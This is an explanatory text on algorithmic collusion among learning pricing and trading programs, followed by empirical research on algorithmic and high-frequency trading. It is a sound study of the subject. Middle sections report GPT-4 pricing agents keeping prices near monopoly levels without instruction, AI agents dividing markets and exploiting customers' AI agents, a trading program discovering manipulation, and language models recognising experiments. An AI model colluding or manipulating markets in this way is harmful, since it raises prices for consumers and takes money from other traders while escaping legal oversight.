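Real sellers and traders, unlike the businesses in Magentic Marketplace, often use programs that adjust to results. When several of these programs share a market, they also adjust to each other and may end up competing less, at the expense of everyone who trades with them. Economists have discussed this danger since about 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). It became prominent in 2020, when Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to.

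### How Q-learning works

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, and so do the main simulations of securities trading. Such a program keeps its estimates in a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. The number in a cell, Q, covers all the profit the program expects from then on, not just the next payment. After every action, the program updates one cell:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × best Q(s′)]

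Here s is the situation, x the action, π the profit just made and s′ the next situation. Best Q(s′) is the highest estimate in the row for s′. The discount factor ρ makes later profits count for less than immediate ones, and the forgetting rate α sets the weight given to the latest result.

Suppose a program trades shares with a discount factor of ρ = 0.95 and a learning rate of α = 0.01. A steady profit of $100 per period is worth 100/(1 − 0.95) = $2,000, and the program starts with that estimate for buying 100 shares. It buys them but makes only $60. If its best estimate for the next situation is also $2,000, the latest result is 60 + 0.95 × 2,000 = $1,960, and the estimate for buying falls to 0.99 × 2,000 + 0.01 × 1,960 = $1,999.60.

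Most of the time the program takes the action with the highest estimate (exploitation), but sometimes it picks an action at random (exploration). The chance of a random pick shrinks toward zero during training. The program needs no information about the market, not even whether it has competitors.

### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues let such programs set prices in a simulated market, which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) later reused in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 per unit to make. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1 sells

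q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. When each firm chooses its best price given the other's, both charge about $1.47 and earn $22.30 per period. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn $33.70 from each.

If both firms charge $1.92, either can temporarily raise its profit by cutting its price. At $1.66, it earns $41.20, a gain of $7.50, while its rival's profit falls to $20.00. But if the rival cuts its price in response, and both fall back to the competitive price for even one period, the firm that cut first loses $11.40, more than it gained. So a firm that expects this response has no reason to cut its price.

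The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also learned to respond when one of them cut its price, by charging lower prices for several periods and then gradually returning to the high ones. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), economists call this autonomous algorithmic collusion because no human designed the programs to collude.

### Traders who hold back on good information

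Traders in a securities market collude by placing smaller orders. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulate this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In each period, participants trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire.

- Two speculators know exactly what the asset will be worth at the end of the period.
- Noise traders buy or sell at random, for example because they need cash.
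- Inattentive investors ignore the news. They compare the price with the asset's usual value and buy more when it looks cheap.
- A market maker sees the total orders from speculators and noise traders, but can't tell them apart. It sets the price to limit both its pricing errors and the stock it gets stuck with.

The speculators' own orders move the price against them. Suppose the asset is usually worth $100, the speculators know it is worth $103 this time, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. The table shows three possible outcomes.

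| Outcome | Shares bought | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculators compete | 100 and 100 | $102.00 | $100.00 and $100.00 |
| Speculators act as a cartel | 75 and 75 | $101.50 | $112.50 and $112.50 |
| One speculator breaks the cartel | 112 and 75 | $101.87 | $126.56 and $84.75 |

In the competitive outcome, neither speculator can gain by changing its own order. A cartel earns more by buying less, because the price stays further below $103. Dou and colleagues measure collusion as the share of the cartel's extra profit that the speculators capture, so 0 is full competition and 1 is a perfect cartel.

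Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program chose among 15 order sizes based on the asset's last price, last value and current value. These three variables give 3,100 possible situations, so each program's table had 46,500 cells, one for each combination of situation and order size. The researchers ran every experiment 1,000 times.

When there was little noise trading, the programs captured about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn. This made their profits about 10 percent higher than under competition, which is consistent with the example above, where a perfect cartel earns 12.5 percent more.

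### Collusion by punishment

With little noise and many inattentive investors, the previous price shows how heavily the speculators traded. For an asset worth $103, a price of $101.50 means that they all held back, while $101.87 means that at least one did not. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a small price move and heavily after a large one, which economists call a price-trigger strategy.

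Dou and colleagues confirmed this by disturbing the trained programs. An unexpected order equal to about 0.25 percent of a speculator's usual order had no effect. Unexpected orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all made the programs trade heavily in the next period, by similar amounts, and then more weakly in the one after. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period, it made extra money at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded heavily and earned less than usual. Collusion dropped to zero in the most telling test, which removed the last price from the information the programs could use.

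Early in training, each program's rivals traded at random and heavy trading was more profitable, so all the programs learned to trade heavily. Once they all did, heavy trading became less profitable, and the programs lowered their estimates of its profits. Through occasional random trials, they then learned that cautious trading was more profitable after a small price move. Cautious trading keeps price moves small, so the programs kept encountering the same situation and the habit became established. After a large price move, heavy trading remained the best choice, and this response serves as the punishment.

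This kind of collusion weakened when there were more than about four speculators or when the programs gave less weight to future profits. Economic theory predicts both effects for human cartels.

### Collusion by learning bias

When there is a lot of noise trading, or there are few inattentive investors, the last price shows little about what the speculators did, so punishment can't work. The programs still traded cautiously and earned profits above the competitive level, but for a reason other than punishment.

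In the earlier example, the program estimates that buying 100 shares is worth $2,000. Suppose it also estimates that buying 75 shares is worth $1,970. In one period, noise traders buy heavily at the same time as the program, and it loses $5,000. The latest result is −5,000 + 1,900 = −$3,100, so the estimate for 100 shares falls to 0.99 × 2,000 − 0.01 × 3,100 = $1,949. The program now buys 75 shares and rarely tries 100 again, so the estimate for 100 stays too low. If it had gained $5,000 by luck, the estimate would have risen to $2,049, the program would have kept buying 100 shares, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. Estimates that are too low because of bad luck therefore last longer than estimates that are too high because of good luck. Profits vary most on large orders, so those are the orders the program is most likely to stop using.

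When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more heavily in this noisy market, the other did not react, then or later. They call this collusion through "artificial stupidity" and the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence". Collusion is strongest when noise is very low or very high, and weaker in between, where neither mechanism works well.

They concede in a later version that the learning bias may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, because the algorithms don't punish each other. But it affects other traders in much the same way as collusion.

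### Who pays for it

Both kinds of collusion make prices less accurate. In the example above, speculators who captured three quarters of the cartel's extra profit would buy 87.5 shares each and move the price to $101.75, instead of the $102 it would reach under competition. Dou and colleagues measure the information in prices by dividing the variance of the speculators' orders by the variance of the noise traders' orders. By this measure, prices in the example would carry about 23 percent less information than under competition. In the simulations, liquidity was also lower when there was more collusion. Dou and colleagues consider a market more liquid when the market maker has to take less of a random order into its own stock.

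The table shows average trading profits per period in a market with many inattentive investors. The market maker roughly breaks even in each case.

| Noise trading | Each program | Inattentive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| High | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Very high | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Most of these gains come from the speculators' information, and only a small part from collusion. Under the model's formulas, competing speculators would earn about 49 each, so with low noise the investors would lose about 98 even without collusion, and roughly 10 more with it.

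That extra 10 is a transfer. The loss to society would come from less accurate prices, but the model has no company or lender that uses prices to make decisions. Few investments seem to depend on a slightly better price for options that expire within hours. The harm could be greater if programs colluded in long-lived assets such as shares, which the simulation doesn't include.

### Programs that plan ahead

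The programs above only react to what has happened. In a second paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave trading programs a planning module that estimates how today's trades will affect tomorrow's prices. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026) summarizes the paper. The simulated market also contains trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and a limited number of traders who bet against mispricing.

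In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein describes how the programs learned to buy together when an asset's value rises, pushing the price above the new value. Trend followers join in, and the programs then sell to them as the price comes back. Suppose the value rises from $100 to $102. The programs buy at an average of $102, the price climbs to $107, and they sell at an average of $105. They gain $3 per share, and the trend followers who bought at $105 hold an asset worth $102. Goldstein compares the reversal to a crash. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

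Such a scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the price reaches $107, each program has an incentive to sell before the others, which would break the plan just when it has succeeded. Punishment is also weak, because if one program spoils the plan early and no bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing it. The programs overcame both problems with more elaborate price triggers, and they adopted the scheme when trend following was strong. The bubble is a way of taking money from other traders, unlike the price increase in Saxena and colleagues' forecasting experiment, where advisers were rewarded for agreeing.

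An earlier simulation suggests that whether a trading program learns to manipulate prices depends on how it is trained. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), a program that learned by trial and error discovered manipulation without being designed for it, but only when its own trades moved prices in the simulated market. It could not discover manipulation when it trained on past prices, because its trades couldn't change them. Firms often develop trading strategies by testing them on past prices, and a firm that relies on this method alone is less likely to produce a manipulative program by accident.

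### Training time, settings and smarter rivals

Q-learning programs need a lot of training. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one decision per second during New York trading hours, 20 million periods take more than three years, and 50 billion take about 8,500 years. At a thousand decisions per second, the shortest runs would fit into one trading day, but the model also requires fresh news about the asset's value in every period, and news doesn't arrive that often.

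Firms can train trading programs in simulated markets before using them on an exchange. The programs face different rivals there, however, and a program that has learned to cooperate with a copy of itself may trade against a rival that has not learned to cooperate.

The results also depend on the forgetting rate and on how quickly exploration fades. With low noise, the programs captured between 0.2 and 0.8 of the cartel's extra profit as these settings varied. Dou and colleagues call the result robust, and some collusion did survive in every case, but the fourfold range means that the size of the effect depends largely on the designer's choices. With high noise, the forgetting rate mattered most. At the lowest rate, which makes learning slower but more accurate, the programs captured only 0.1 to 0.2 of the extra profit.

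Collusion by learning bias should also give firms a reason to switch to better programs. Dou and colleagues paired programs with different forgetting rates in the noisy market. Two programs with the highest rate captured about 0.8 each. If one switched to the lowest rate, it captured about 1.2 and its rival about 0.1. If the rival then switched too, both captured about 0.2. Each firm would therefore profit from switching, and once both had switched, most of the collusion would be gone.

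Dou and colleagues expect the opposite. When they let the programs choose their own forgetting rates, both tended to choose high rates and shared the larger profits. But a trading firm's engineers usually choose the settings, seeking an advantage over other firms. Collusion by punishment held up better when the programs' forgetting rates differed.

All of these rivals were still Q-learning programs. Yang (2025), in slides also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, points out that such programs have no model of their opponent and can't reason about strategy. Research reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that a program's design can determine whether prices end up competitive. The most important design choice is whether the program learns only from the action it took or also works out what other actions would have earned. In the example above,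 a program that did both would keep updating its estimate for 100 shares even while buying 75, so one bad day could not rule out the larger order.

### Language models that set prices

Long training is less of an obstacle for language models, which are already trained. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The researchers instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, giving the demand formula or telling it that its competitor was a program.

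Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets included an instruction to try many pricing strategies. One also included an instruction to avoid anything that undermined profitability, and the other included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Over the last 50 periods, both sets led to prices above the competitive level. The set that stressed profitability led to clearly higher prices than the other, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to a monopolist's.

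One reason may be that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in their notes, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether this concern affects prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against price wars, and let the agent choose again. It set substantially higher prices. But the agents mentioned price wars in fewer than 3 sentences in 1,000, so concern about them can only be part of the explanation.

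The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, with random changes in demand and with different pricing agents for the two firms. Similar behavior appeared in auctions. In other experiments, language models divided markets among themselves. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulated firms that could not communicate but came to specialize in different goods. It also describes shopping platforms and sellers that separately learned to exploit the same weaknesses in customers' AI agents, which made customers pay more.

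Variety among agents makes collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines agents that differ in how much they value future profits. In the pricing market above, an agent that cuts its price gains $7.50 now and loses $11.40 in the next period if the rival retaliates for one period. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 values that loss at $10.83 today and keeps its price, while an agent with a factor of 0.6 values it at $6.84 and cuts. Real firms also differ in their models, instructions and information, and real markets usually have more competitors than the two in most of these simulations.

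### From simulations to petrol stations

Goldstein argues that there is less reason to doubt that results carry over to real markets when the experiments are on AI agents rather than people. People may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, while AI agents "do not know the difference". This is true of Q-learning programs, because the same program behaves the same way anywhere if it gets the same inputs.

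Real markets have more participants than the simulations, changing conditions and rivals with other software, and the simulations show that such differences can decide the result. The type of AI matters too. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) gave Q-learning programs and language models the same decision about whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. The Q-learning programs coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund might default. The language models analyzed the problem better but made differing predictions about what others would do.

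Language models may also recognize that they are in an experiment, and several in Saxena and colleagues' study showed signs of doing so. Goldstein's argument therefore removes only the doubt about whether simple programs behave differently when observed. Evidence from real markets is still needed to judge whether the simulated market resembles a real one.

The most important field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports Assad and colleagues' finding that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software simply set better prices, for example by charging more at busy times, a station that adopted it alone should have benefited too, so the pattern fits programs that respond to each other.

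This doesn't prove that the pricing algorithms learned to punish price cuts. Software with fixed rules could have the same effect. If both stations match any price cut within minutes, neither wins customers by cutting, so neither cuts its price. Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and something else may have changed in the places where both adopted it.

Other studies also find higher prices. Brown and MacKay found that when some sellers adopt faster pricing software than others, prices rise for all of them. Musolff found repricing on Amazon that looks like tacit collusion, meaning cooperation without an agreement. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others in which companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. Together, these studies make it likely that pricing software has raised some prices, but they can't show how much of the increase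 is due to learning.

No similar evidence exists for securities, although learning programs have reached the exchanges. Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type based on trial-and-error learning. But Goldstein points out that researchers don't have data showing which traders use which algorithms, so they can't make the comparison that was possible for petrol stations.

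### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement. In the United States, investigators traditionally need evidence that competitors communicated or shared an intention, because experience and experiments suggest that people rarely keep prices high without talking to each other. Learning programs can keep prices high without exchanging messages, so investigators may have nothing to find. Fortune (2025) reports that regulators have taken an interest in Dou and Goldstein's work for this reason. The law on price manipulation has a similar problem because it has also relied on proof of intent.

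Some critics think "collusion" is the wrong word here. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. The objection has some force for securities trading, because a speculator has no duty to trade heavily on what it knows, and a fund that places small orders after losing money on large ones is behaving as a cautious investor would. But other traders lose the same amount whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

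One alternative, which the economist Joseph Harrington discussed in 2018, is to define collusion as using a strategy that keeps prices high by rewarding competitors for high prices and punishing them for low ones. Regulators could test for this much as Dou and colleagues did, by forcing a copy of a program to deviate from its usual strategy and watching how the others react. The test would detect collusion sustained by punishment but miss the learning bias, because programs with that bias do not react to the deviation.

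Regulators could instead look at results and act when profits exceed the competitive level. Researchers can calculate that level in a simulation, but in a real market nobody knows the costs and information of every participant. A firm may also earn high profits because it is better than its rivals.

Checking a language model's instructions would not be enough. Both sets of instructions in Fish and colleagues' experiment look harmless, and an official reading them would probably not guess which one led to near-monopoly profits. A company could still be responsible for testing what its software does. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

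Existing law fits better when competitors get their software from the same supplier. Lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when firms coordinate through a common partner instead of directly, and Dou and colleagues compare the use of similar AI models by many traders to such an arrangement. Investigators could check the supplier's contracts, product descriptions and sales messages for promises of higher prices, whereas they would have no such records if the firms had built their programs separately.

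## What trading records show about algorithmic and high-frequency trading

Exchange records show quotes, trades and cancellations, often to a fraction of a second, but rarely which program sent an order. Economists have used these records to study how trading costs and the information in prices changed as programs took over from people.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Between early 2001 and the end of 2005, electronic messages for the average large stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) rose from about 35 a minute to about 250, counting new orders, cancellations and trade reports. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008) used these messages to measure algorithmic trading, because programs revise and cancel orders far more often than people do. In large stocks, the value of trading per message fell from about $7,000 to $1,100, and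 bid-ask spreads narrowed over the same period.

This doesn't prove that programs narrowed the spreads. Narrow spreads could instead have attracted the programs, since programs that trade often do best in stocks that are already cheap to trade. Or a calmer market could have narrowed spreads in every stock while algorithmic trading grew for other reasons.

Hendershott and colleagues found that a stock's spread was narrower in months when it had more algorithmic trading. When they also removed the changes that all stocks shared in a given month, the relationship reversed, and stocks in which algorithmic trading grew faster than elsewhere tended to have wider spreads.

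A natural experiment can show whether algorithmic trading causes changes in spreads or only coincides with them. It needs an outside event that increases algorithmic trading in some stocks but not others, for reasons unrelated to their spreads. Suppose stocks A and B both have spreads of 10 basis points in January, and the exchange then makes it easier for programs to trade stock A. By March, the spread is 7 for A and 9 for B. B's spread fell by 1 basis point without the change, so the change accounts for only 2 of the 3 basis points by which A's spread fell.

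### The New York Stock Exchange automates its quotes

Until 2003, clerks typed in the best bid and ask for each NYSE stock by hand, and they could barely keep up. They worked for the stock's specialist, its designated market maker on the trading floor. On January 29, 2003, the exchange began introducing autoquote, software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. The exchange started with six heavily traded large stocks, added more than 200 others over the next two months, and switched the rest on May 27.

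With autoquote, a program could immediately detect an unusually wide spread and offer a better price. Messages rose by about 50 percent in the most active stocks. Hendershott and colleagues find it hard to believe that human traders changed their behavior by nearly that much.

Autoquote was the only change to the market's rules between January and May, and this was close to accidental. The exchange had wanted autoquote mainly to free its specialists for another new service, a standing quote for large trades, but a dispute with data companies delayed that service until June. The first stocks to switch were larger and more active than the others, and their specialists were more open to new technology, but the stocks differed little in other ways.

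Hendershott and colleagues studied 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. They used autoquote as what economists call an instrument, estimating how much it raised algorithmic trading and then how spreads responded to that increase alone. The method works only if autoquote affected spreads solely through algorithmic trading.

Autoquote may have distorted the measurements, because it showed orders that had previously been in the book but not on the screen. Hendershott and colleagues argue that this alone would have raised measured trading costs, but they fell. Fresher quotes may also have helped human traders to compete, which is harder to rule out.

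The main measure of trading cost is the effective half-spread, the distance between the price someone pays and the mid price at that moment. In the largest fifth of stocks, it fell by 0.17 basis points when autoquote arrived, from an average of about 3.6, which saves 17 cents on a $10,000 purchase. In the next two size groups, it fell by 0.21 and 0.23 basis points. The gap between the posted bid and ask narrowed by more, but fewer shares were on offer at the best price. Hendershott and colleagues calculate that even large traders probably benefited, because in the largest stocks an increase in algorithmic trading that narrowed the quoted spread by 10 percent reduced the amount on offer by only about 4 percent.

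The instrument showed reliable effects on spreads only in the two largest size groups. Most small stocks switched together on the last day, which left few unswitched stocks to compare them with. Programs may also have traded small stocks less. The results therefore can't show whether algorithmic trading helped in small stocks.

### Why market makers earned more

The spread also pays market makers for the risk of trading with someone who knows more. Suppose the mid price is $20.00 and a market maker sells a share at $20.02. Five minutes later, the mid price is $20.015. The buyer paid two cents above the original mid price, of which the market maker lost 1.5 cents to the rise in price and kept 0.5 cents. Economists call the 1.5 cents the price impact and the 0.5 cents the realized spread.

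After autoquote, price impact in larger stocks fell sharply. Programs could cancel or change a quote when the market moved, so faster or better-informed traders found fewer outdated quotes to trade against. A larger share of price changes came through new quotes rather than trades. In the example, if price impact fell from 1.5 cents to 1.0 and the spread from 2.0 to 1.8, the market maker would keep 0.8 cents instead of 0.5, even though buyers would pay less.

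This surprised Hendershott and colleagues, who had expected programs to compete away market makers' revenue. They suggest that few firms had good programs in 2003 and that rivals needed time to build them. Specialists took part in fewer trades in the largest stocks, so the extra revenue probably went to other firms. Traders and the programs' owners therefore shared the gain, part of which came from people who had profited from old quotes.

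Hendershott and colleagues also estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading would cut losses to informed traders in the largest stocks by 1.2 basis points, more than half of the average loss. Their other figures imply that autoquote raised algorithmic trading by only about a fifth of that amount, so the estimate assumes that the effect continues at the same rate far beyond the change they observed. This makes it less reliable than their estimate of autoquote's direct effect.

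*Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality*, a later study, covers 42 stock markets in many countries between 2001 and 2011. It uses the start of co-location, a service that lets trading firms put their computers next to the exchange's, as an instrument for algorithmic trading. Like the earlier evidence, it shows that algorithmic trading improved liquidity and made prices more efficient, more so in large stocks than in small ones, but it also shows that algorithmic trading made prices more volatile over short periods.

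### Fast traders and the information in prices

Hendershott and colleagues could not tell fast trading firms from slower users of algorithms. Nasdaq later gave researchers a dataset that made this possible. It covers trades in 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009, and marks whether each side of a trade was one of 26 high-frequency firms. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) used it in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* to study whether these firms push prices toward the right level or away from it.

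They split price movements into a permanent part, which they treat as new information, and a temporary part, which they treat as error. Suppose a share is worth $50.00 and a large fund sells it for reasons unrelated to the company, pushing the price down to $49.90 for a minute. A firm that buys at $49.90 helps correct the error. If good news instead makes the share worth $50.20, a firm that buys at $50.05 helps the price reflect the news.

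On average, the fast firms bought before permanent price rises, sold before permanent falls, and traded against temporary pricing errors, including on the most volatile days. This pattern came from their orders that traded immediately. The firms lost money to better-informed traders on orders they left waiting in the book, but the spread and the exchange's rebates more than covered those losses.

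The firms' trades predicted prices at most three or four seconds ahead. Their information came partly from public sources, such as economic announcements, movements in the wider market, and an excess of buyers or sellers in the order book. Prices would probably have reflected most of this information a few seconds later anyway, so Stiglitz's doubt about the value of such brief advantages applies here.

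Brogaard and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how other traders would have behaved without the fast firms. Their data leave out large banks that trade quickly alongside their other business. The fast firms also made trading more expensive for the people whose orders they picked off. Brogaard and colleagues describe Hirschey's finding that buying by fast firms in one second predicted buying by others soon afterward. Fast firms may therefore be anticipating other people's orders in some of the trades that appear to bring information into prices.

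Weller's 2018 study of US stocks found that prices contained less information ahead of scheduled company announcements when there was more algorithmic trading. This fits Stiglitz's argument that fast traders discourage the research that uncovers new information by taking part of the reward for it. Prices can then adjust faster to information that is already in the market while containing less information overall. Weller's result doesn't conflict with that of Brogaard and colleagues, because they measured the speed of adjustment over seconds and Weller measured the amount of information over weeks.

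### Counting races on the London Stock Exchange

Budish and colleagues model a race in which fast firms compete to trade on an outdated quote before its owner can cancel it. Ordinary market data show who won such a race but not whether anyone else took part, because the order book does not record attempts to buy that arrive too late.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses records that include failed attempts to trade or cancel because a firm was too late. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest listed companies. The data cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

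Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at practically the same time. At least one had to succeed, at least one had to fail, and at least one had to be trying to trade rather than cancel an order. The phrase "practically the same time" needs a definition.

Suppose firm A's order reaches the exchange at time zero. The exchange typically takes about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process the order and report the result, and the fastest firms need at least 29 microseconds more to respond. If firm B's order arrives at 100 microseconds, B can't be reacting to A's trade, so both firms must be reacting to something else. If it arrives at 250 microseconds, B may have seen what A did, and Aquilina and colleagues would not count the two orders as a race. They calculated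 the cutoff between these cases separately for each race and capped it at 500 microseconds.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Stocks of the next 250 companies had about 70 a day each. If relevant messages had arrived at random, two would have come within 200 microseconds of each other only about 1.4 times a day in a FTSE 100 stock, so chance explains almost none of the races.

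The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and by 79 on average. In about 4 percent of races, the first message to reach the exchange's systems lost because small random delays inside the exchange put another ahead of it. Races in a typical FTSE 100 stock took a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22 percent of its trading volume.

Six firms accounted for 82 percent of race wins and 87 percent of race losses. This fits the model, in which equally fast firms often win and often lose, while slower firms rarely have a chance. But the market differed from the simplest version of the model, in which fast firms provide all the quotes and race to cancel them. About 90 percent of London's races ended with a trade and 10 percent with a cancellation. The six firms took 80 percent of the shares traded in races but supplied 42 percent. Four of the six took about five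 shares for every one they supplied.

Most of the quotes came from slower participants, who tried to cancel in less than 8 percent of the races that involved their quotes. By the time they knew a quote was out of date, someone had usually traded on it. The fast firms tried to cancel 35 percent of the time, but when a rival traded on their outdated quotes first, they lost nearly as much per trade as the slower participants did.

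In about 12 percent of races, someone had just posted a more attractive price in the same stock, so the fast firms may have been competing to accept it rather than reacting to news from elsewhere. Eight percent of races were unprofitable throughout the ten seconds that followed, which suggests that firms were acting on imperfect signals. The model, by contrast, assumes that every racer knows the new value exactly.

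### What the races cost

Aquilina and colleagues measured the profit from a race by comparing its price with the mid price ten seconds later. The average profit was about £2 per race, or half of the smallest allowed price step per share. There were about 71,000 races a day across the 350 companies, worth about £132,000 in total. This is 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races, which bears the cost in the model.

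Half a basis point is 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. A private investor would barely notice it, but a fund that trades £1 billion of shares a year would pay about £50,000.

The effective half-spread in London was a little over 3 basis points, so removing 0.53 would cut it by about 17 percent. Aquilina and colleagues also report that races account for about a third of the spread. That share is larger because it counts the full price impact of races, without subtracting the spread that the winners pay. Suppose someone earns 3 basis points by selling a share to the winner of a race, and the price then rises by 5. The price impact is 5, but the seller has lost only 2. If races are 23 percent of volume, as in the FTSE 100, their price impact is 0.23 × 5 = 1.15 basis points, more than a third of the spread. The net loss is 0.23 × 2 = 0.46. Divided over the 77 percent of trading outside races, this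 is 0.60 basis points, or a fifth of the spread.

The estimates depend on how close together two messages must arrive to count as a race. Firms with slower equipment may still be racing when their messages arrive a millisecond apart. The table compares the main estimate with results for a very short and a fairly long fixed window.

| | 50 microseconds | Main estimate | 3 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
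| Races per FTSE 100 stock per day | 297 | 537 | 800 |
| Share of trading volume | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Cost in basis points of all trading | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Possible cut in the cost of liquidity | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| Worldwide race profits in 2018 | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

A 50-microsecond window misses many real races. With a 3-millisecond window, some of the later messages may be responses to the first trade. The true figure probably lies between the two estimates, but they are far enough apart that 17 percent is only a rough estimate.

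The worldwide figure of about $5 billion a year is less certain than the London ones. Aquilina and colleagues multiplied the London rate by share trading in other countries, with a small adjustment for volatility. Race profits in London closely tracked trading volume, which supports the method within one market. But US trading is split among many exchanges, so a price change on one can set off races on all the others, which could make the cost higher there. The figure also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets busier, the same method gives about $7 billion.

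These billions are the winners' trading profits, not the amount that society loses. If firms spend all of the profit on faster equipment, as the race model predicts, most of it is wasted. If six firms face little competition and keep a large part, that part is a transfer from investors to the firms. The exchange's messages show the profits but not what firms spent to earn them. Aquilina and colleagues mention microwave links, undersea cables, special hardware and skilled staff, so some of the money is wasted, but the share is unknown.

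### How races fit with narrower spreads

Programs reduced losses on old quotes at the NYSE in 2003 and caused them in London in 2015, but these results don't contradict each other because the studies made different comparisons. Hendershott and colleagues compared a market with more programs to one with fewer, while Aquilina and colleagues compared a market full of fast programs to the same market without races.

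Suppose that trading through people costs 6 basis points and trading through programs costs 3.2, including 0.5 for sniping. The programs save investors 2.8 basis points, and eliminating sniping would save them another 0.5. Most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to research that Aquilina and colleagues cite. Firms have kept competing to trade faster since then, but spreads have narrowed much less.

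Rain provides a way to test this. Some firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, which is faster than cable, but heavy rain along the route interrupts the signal. The fastest firms then temporarily lose their advantage, while everyone's programs keep running. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) found that trading costs and losses to better-informed traders fell during these interruptions. Rain between the two cities has little to do with the value of US shares, so the interruptions are a convincing natural experiment. The result supports the view that the speed gap between traders is costly even where automation itself is useful.

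### Costs for large orders

The spread matters most to someone who buys a few hundred shares. A pension fund that buys millions of dollars' worth cares more about how far its own buying pushes up the price.

*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) uses the records of four large institutional investors that traded Swedish shares between January 2011 and March 2013. The records cover 5,136 orders, which on average were worth $2.2 million and took a little over four hours and 156 trades to complete. The Swedish exchange published the names of the firms in every trade, so the researchers could identify ten large high-frequency firms, which took part in almost a third of trading.

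When an institution started to buy, the fast firms generally sold to it, as market makers should. If the order lasted more than about seven hours, they bought back what they had sold and kept buying, in effect betting that the institution would push the price higher. Van Kervel and Menkveld compared this with periods of similar market conditions when none of the four institutions was trading. The early selling appeared there too, but the later buying did not, so the later buying seems to be a response to the orders themselves.

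The fast firms mostly followed orders that proved well informed. The institutions seemed to notice, because their share of trading volume fell by about half after the fast firms turned to following their orders. When the firms followed an order one standard deviation more strongly, it cost the institution $4,480 more to complete. That is about 20 basis points on an average-sized order, far more than the half basis point lost to races.

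But the fast firms may not have caused all of the $4,480. An order based on good information would push up the price even if nobody followed it, and the firms' own gross profit rose by only $850. Van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim a causal effect. They add that people on trading floors also followed large orders, and may have done so more often because brokers could see their clients' instructions. Fast firms may also accept losses when they first trade against orders so that they can find the large ones worth following. In that case, some of what large orders lose goes to smaller ones.

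A Canadian rule change that made high-frequency firms send fewer orders provides better evidence of cause and effect. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, found that spreads then widened, but large institutional trades moved prices less. Informed institutions gained most. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute about two-thirds of the fast firms' competition with large orders to inventory management and one-third to following the order. In inventory management, a firm that has sold shares to a fund buys them back while the fund is still buying, so both compete for the same shares.

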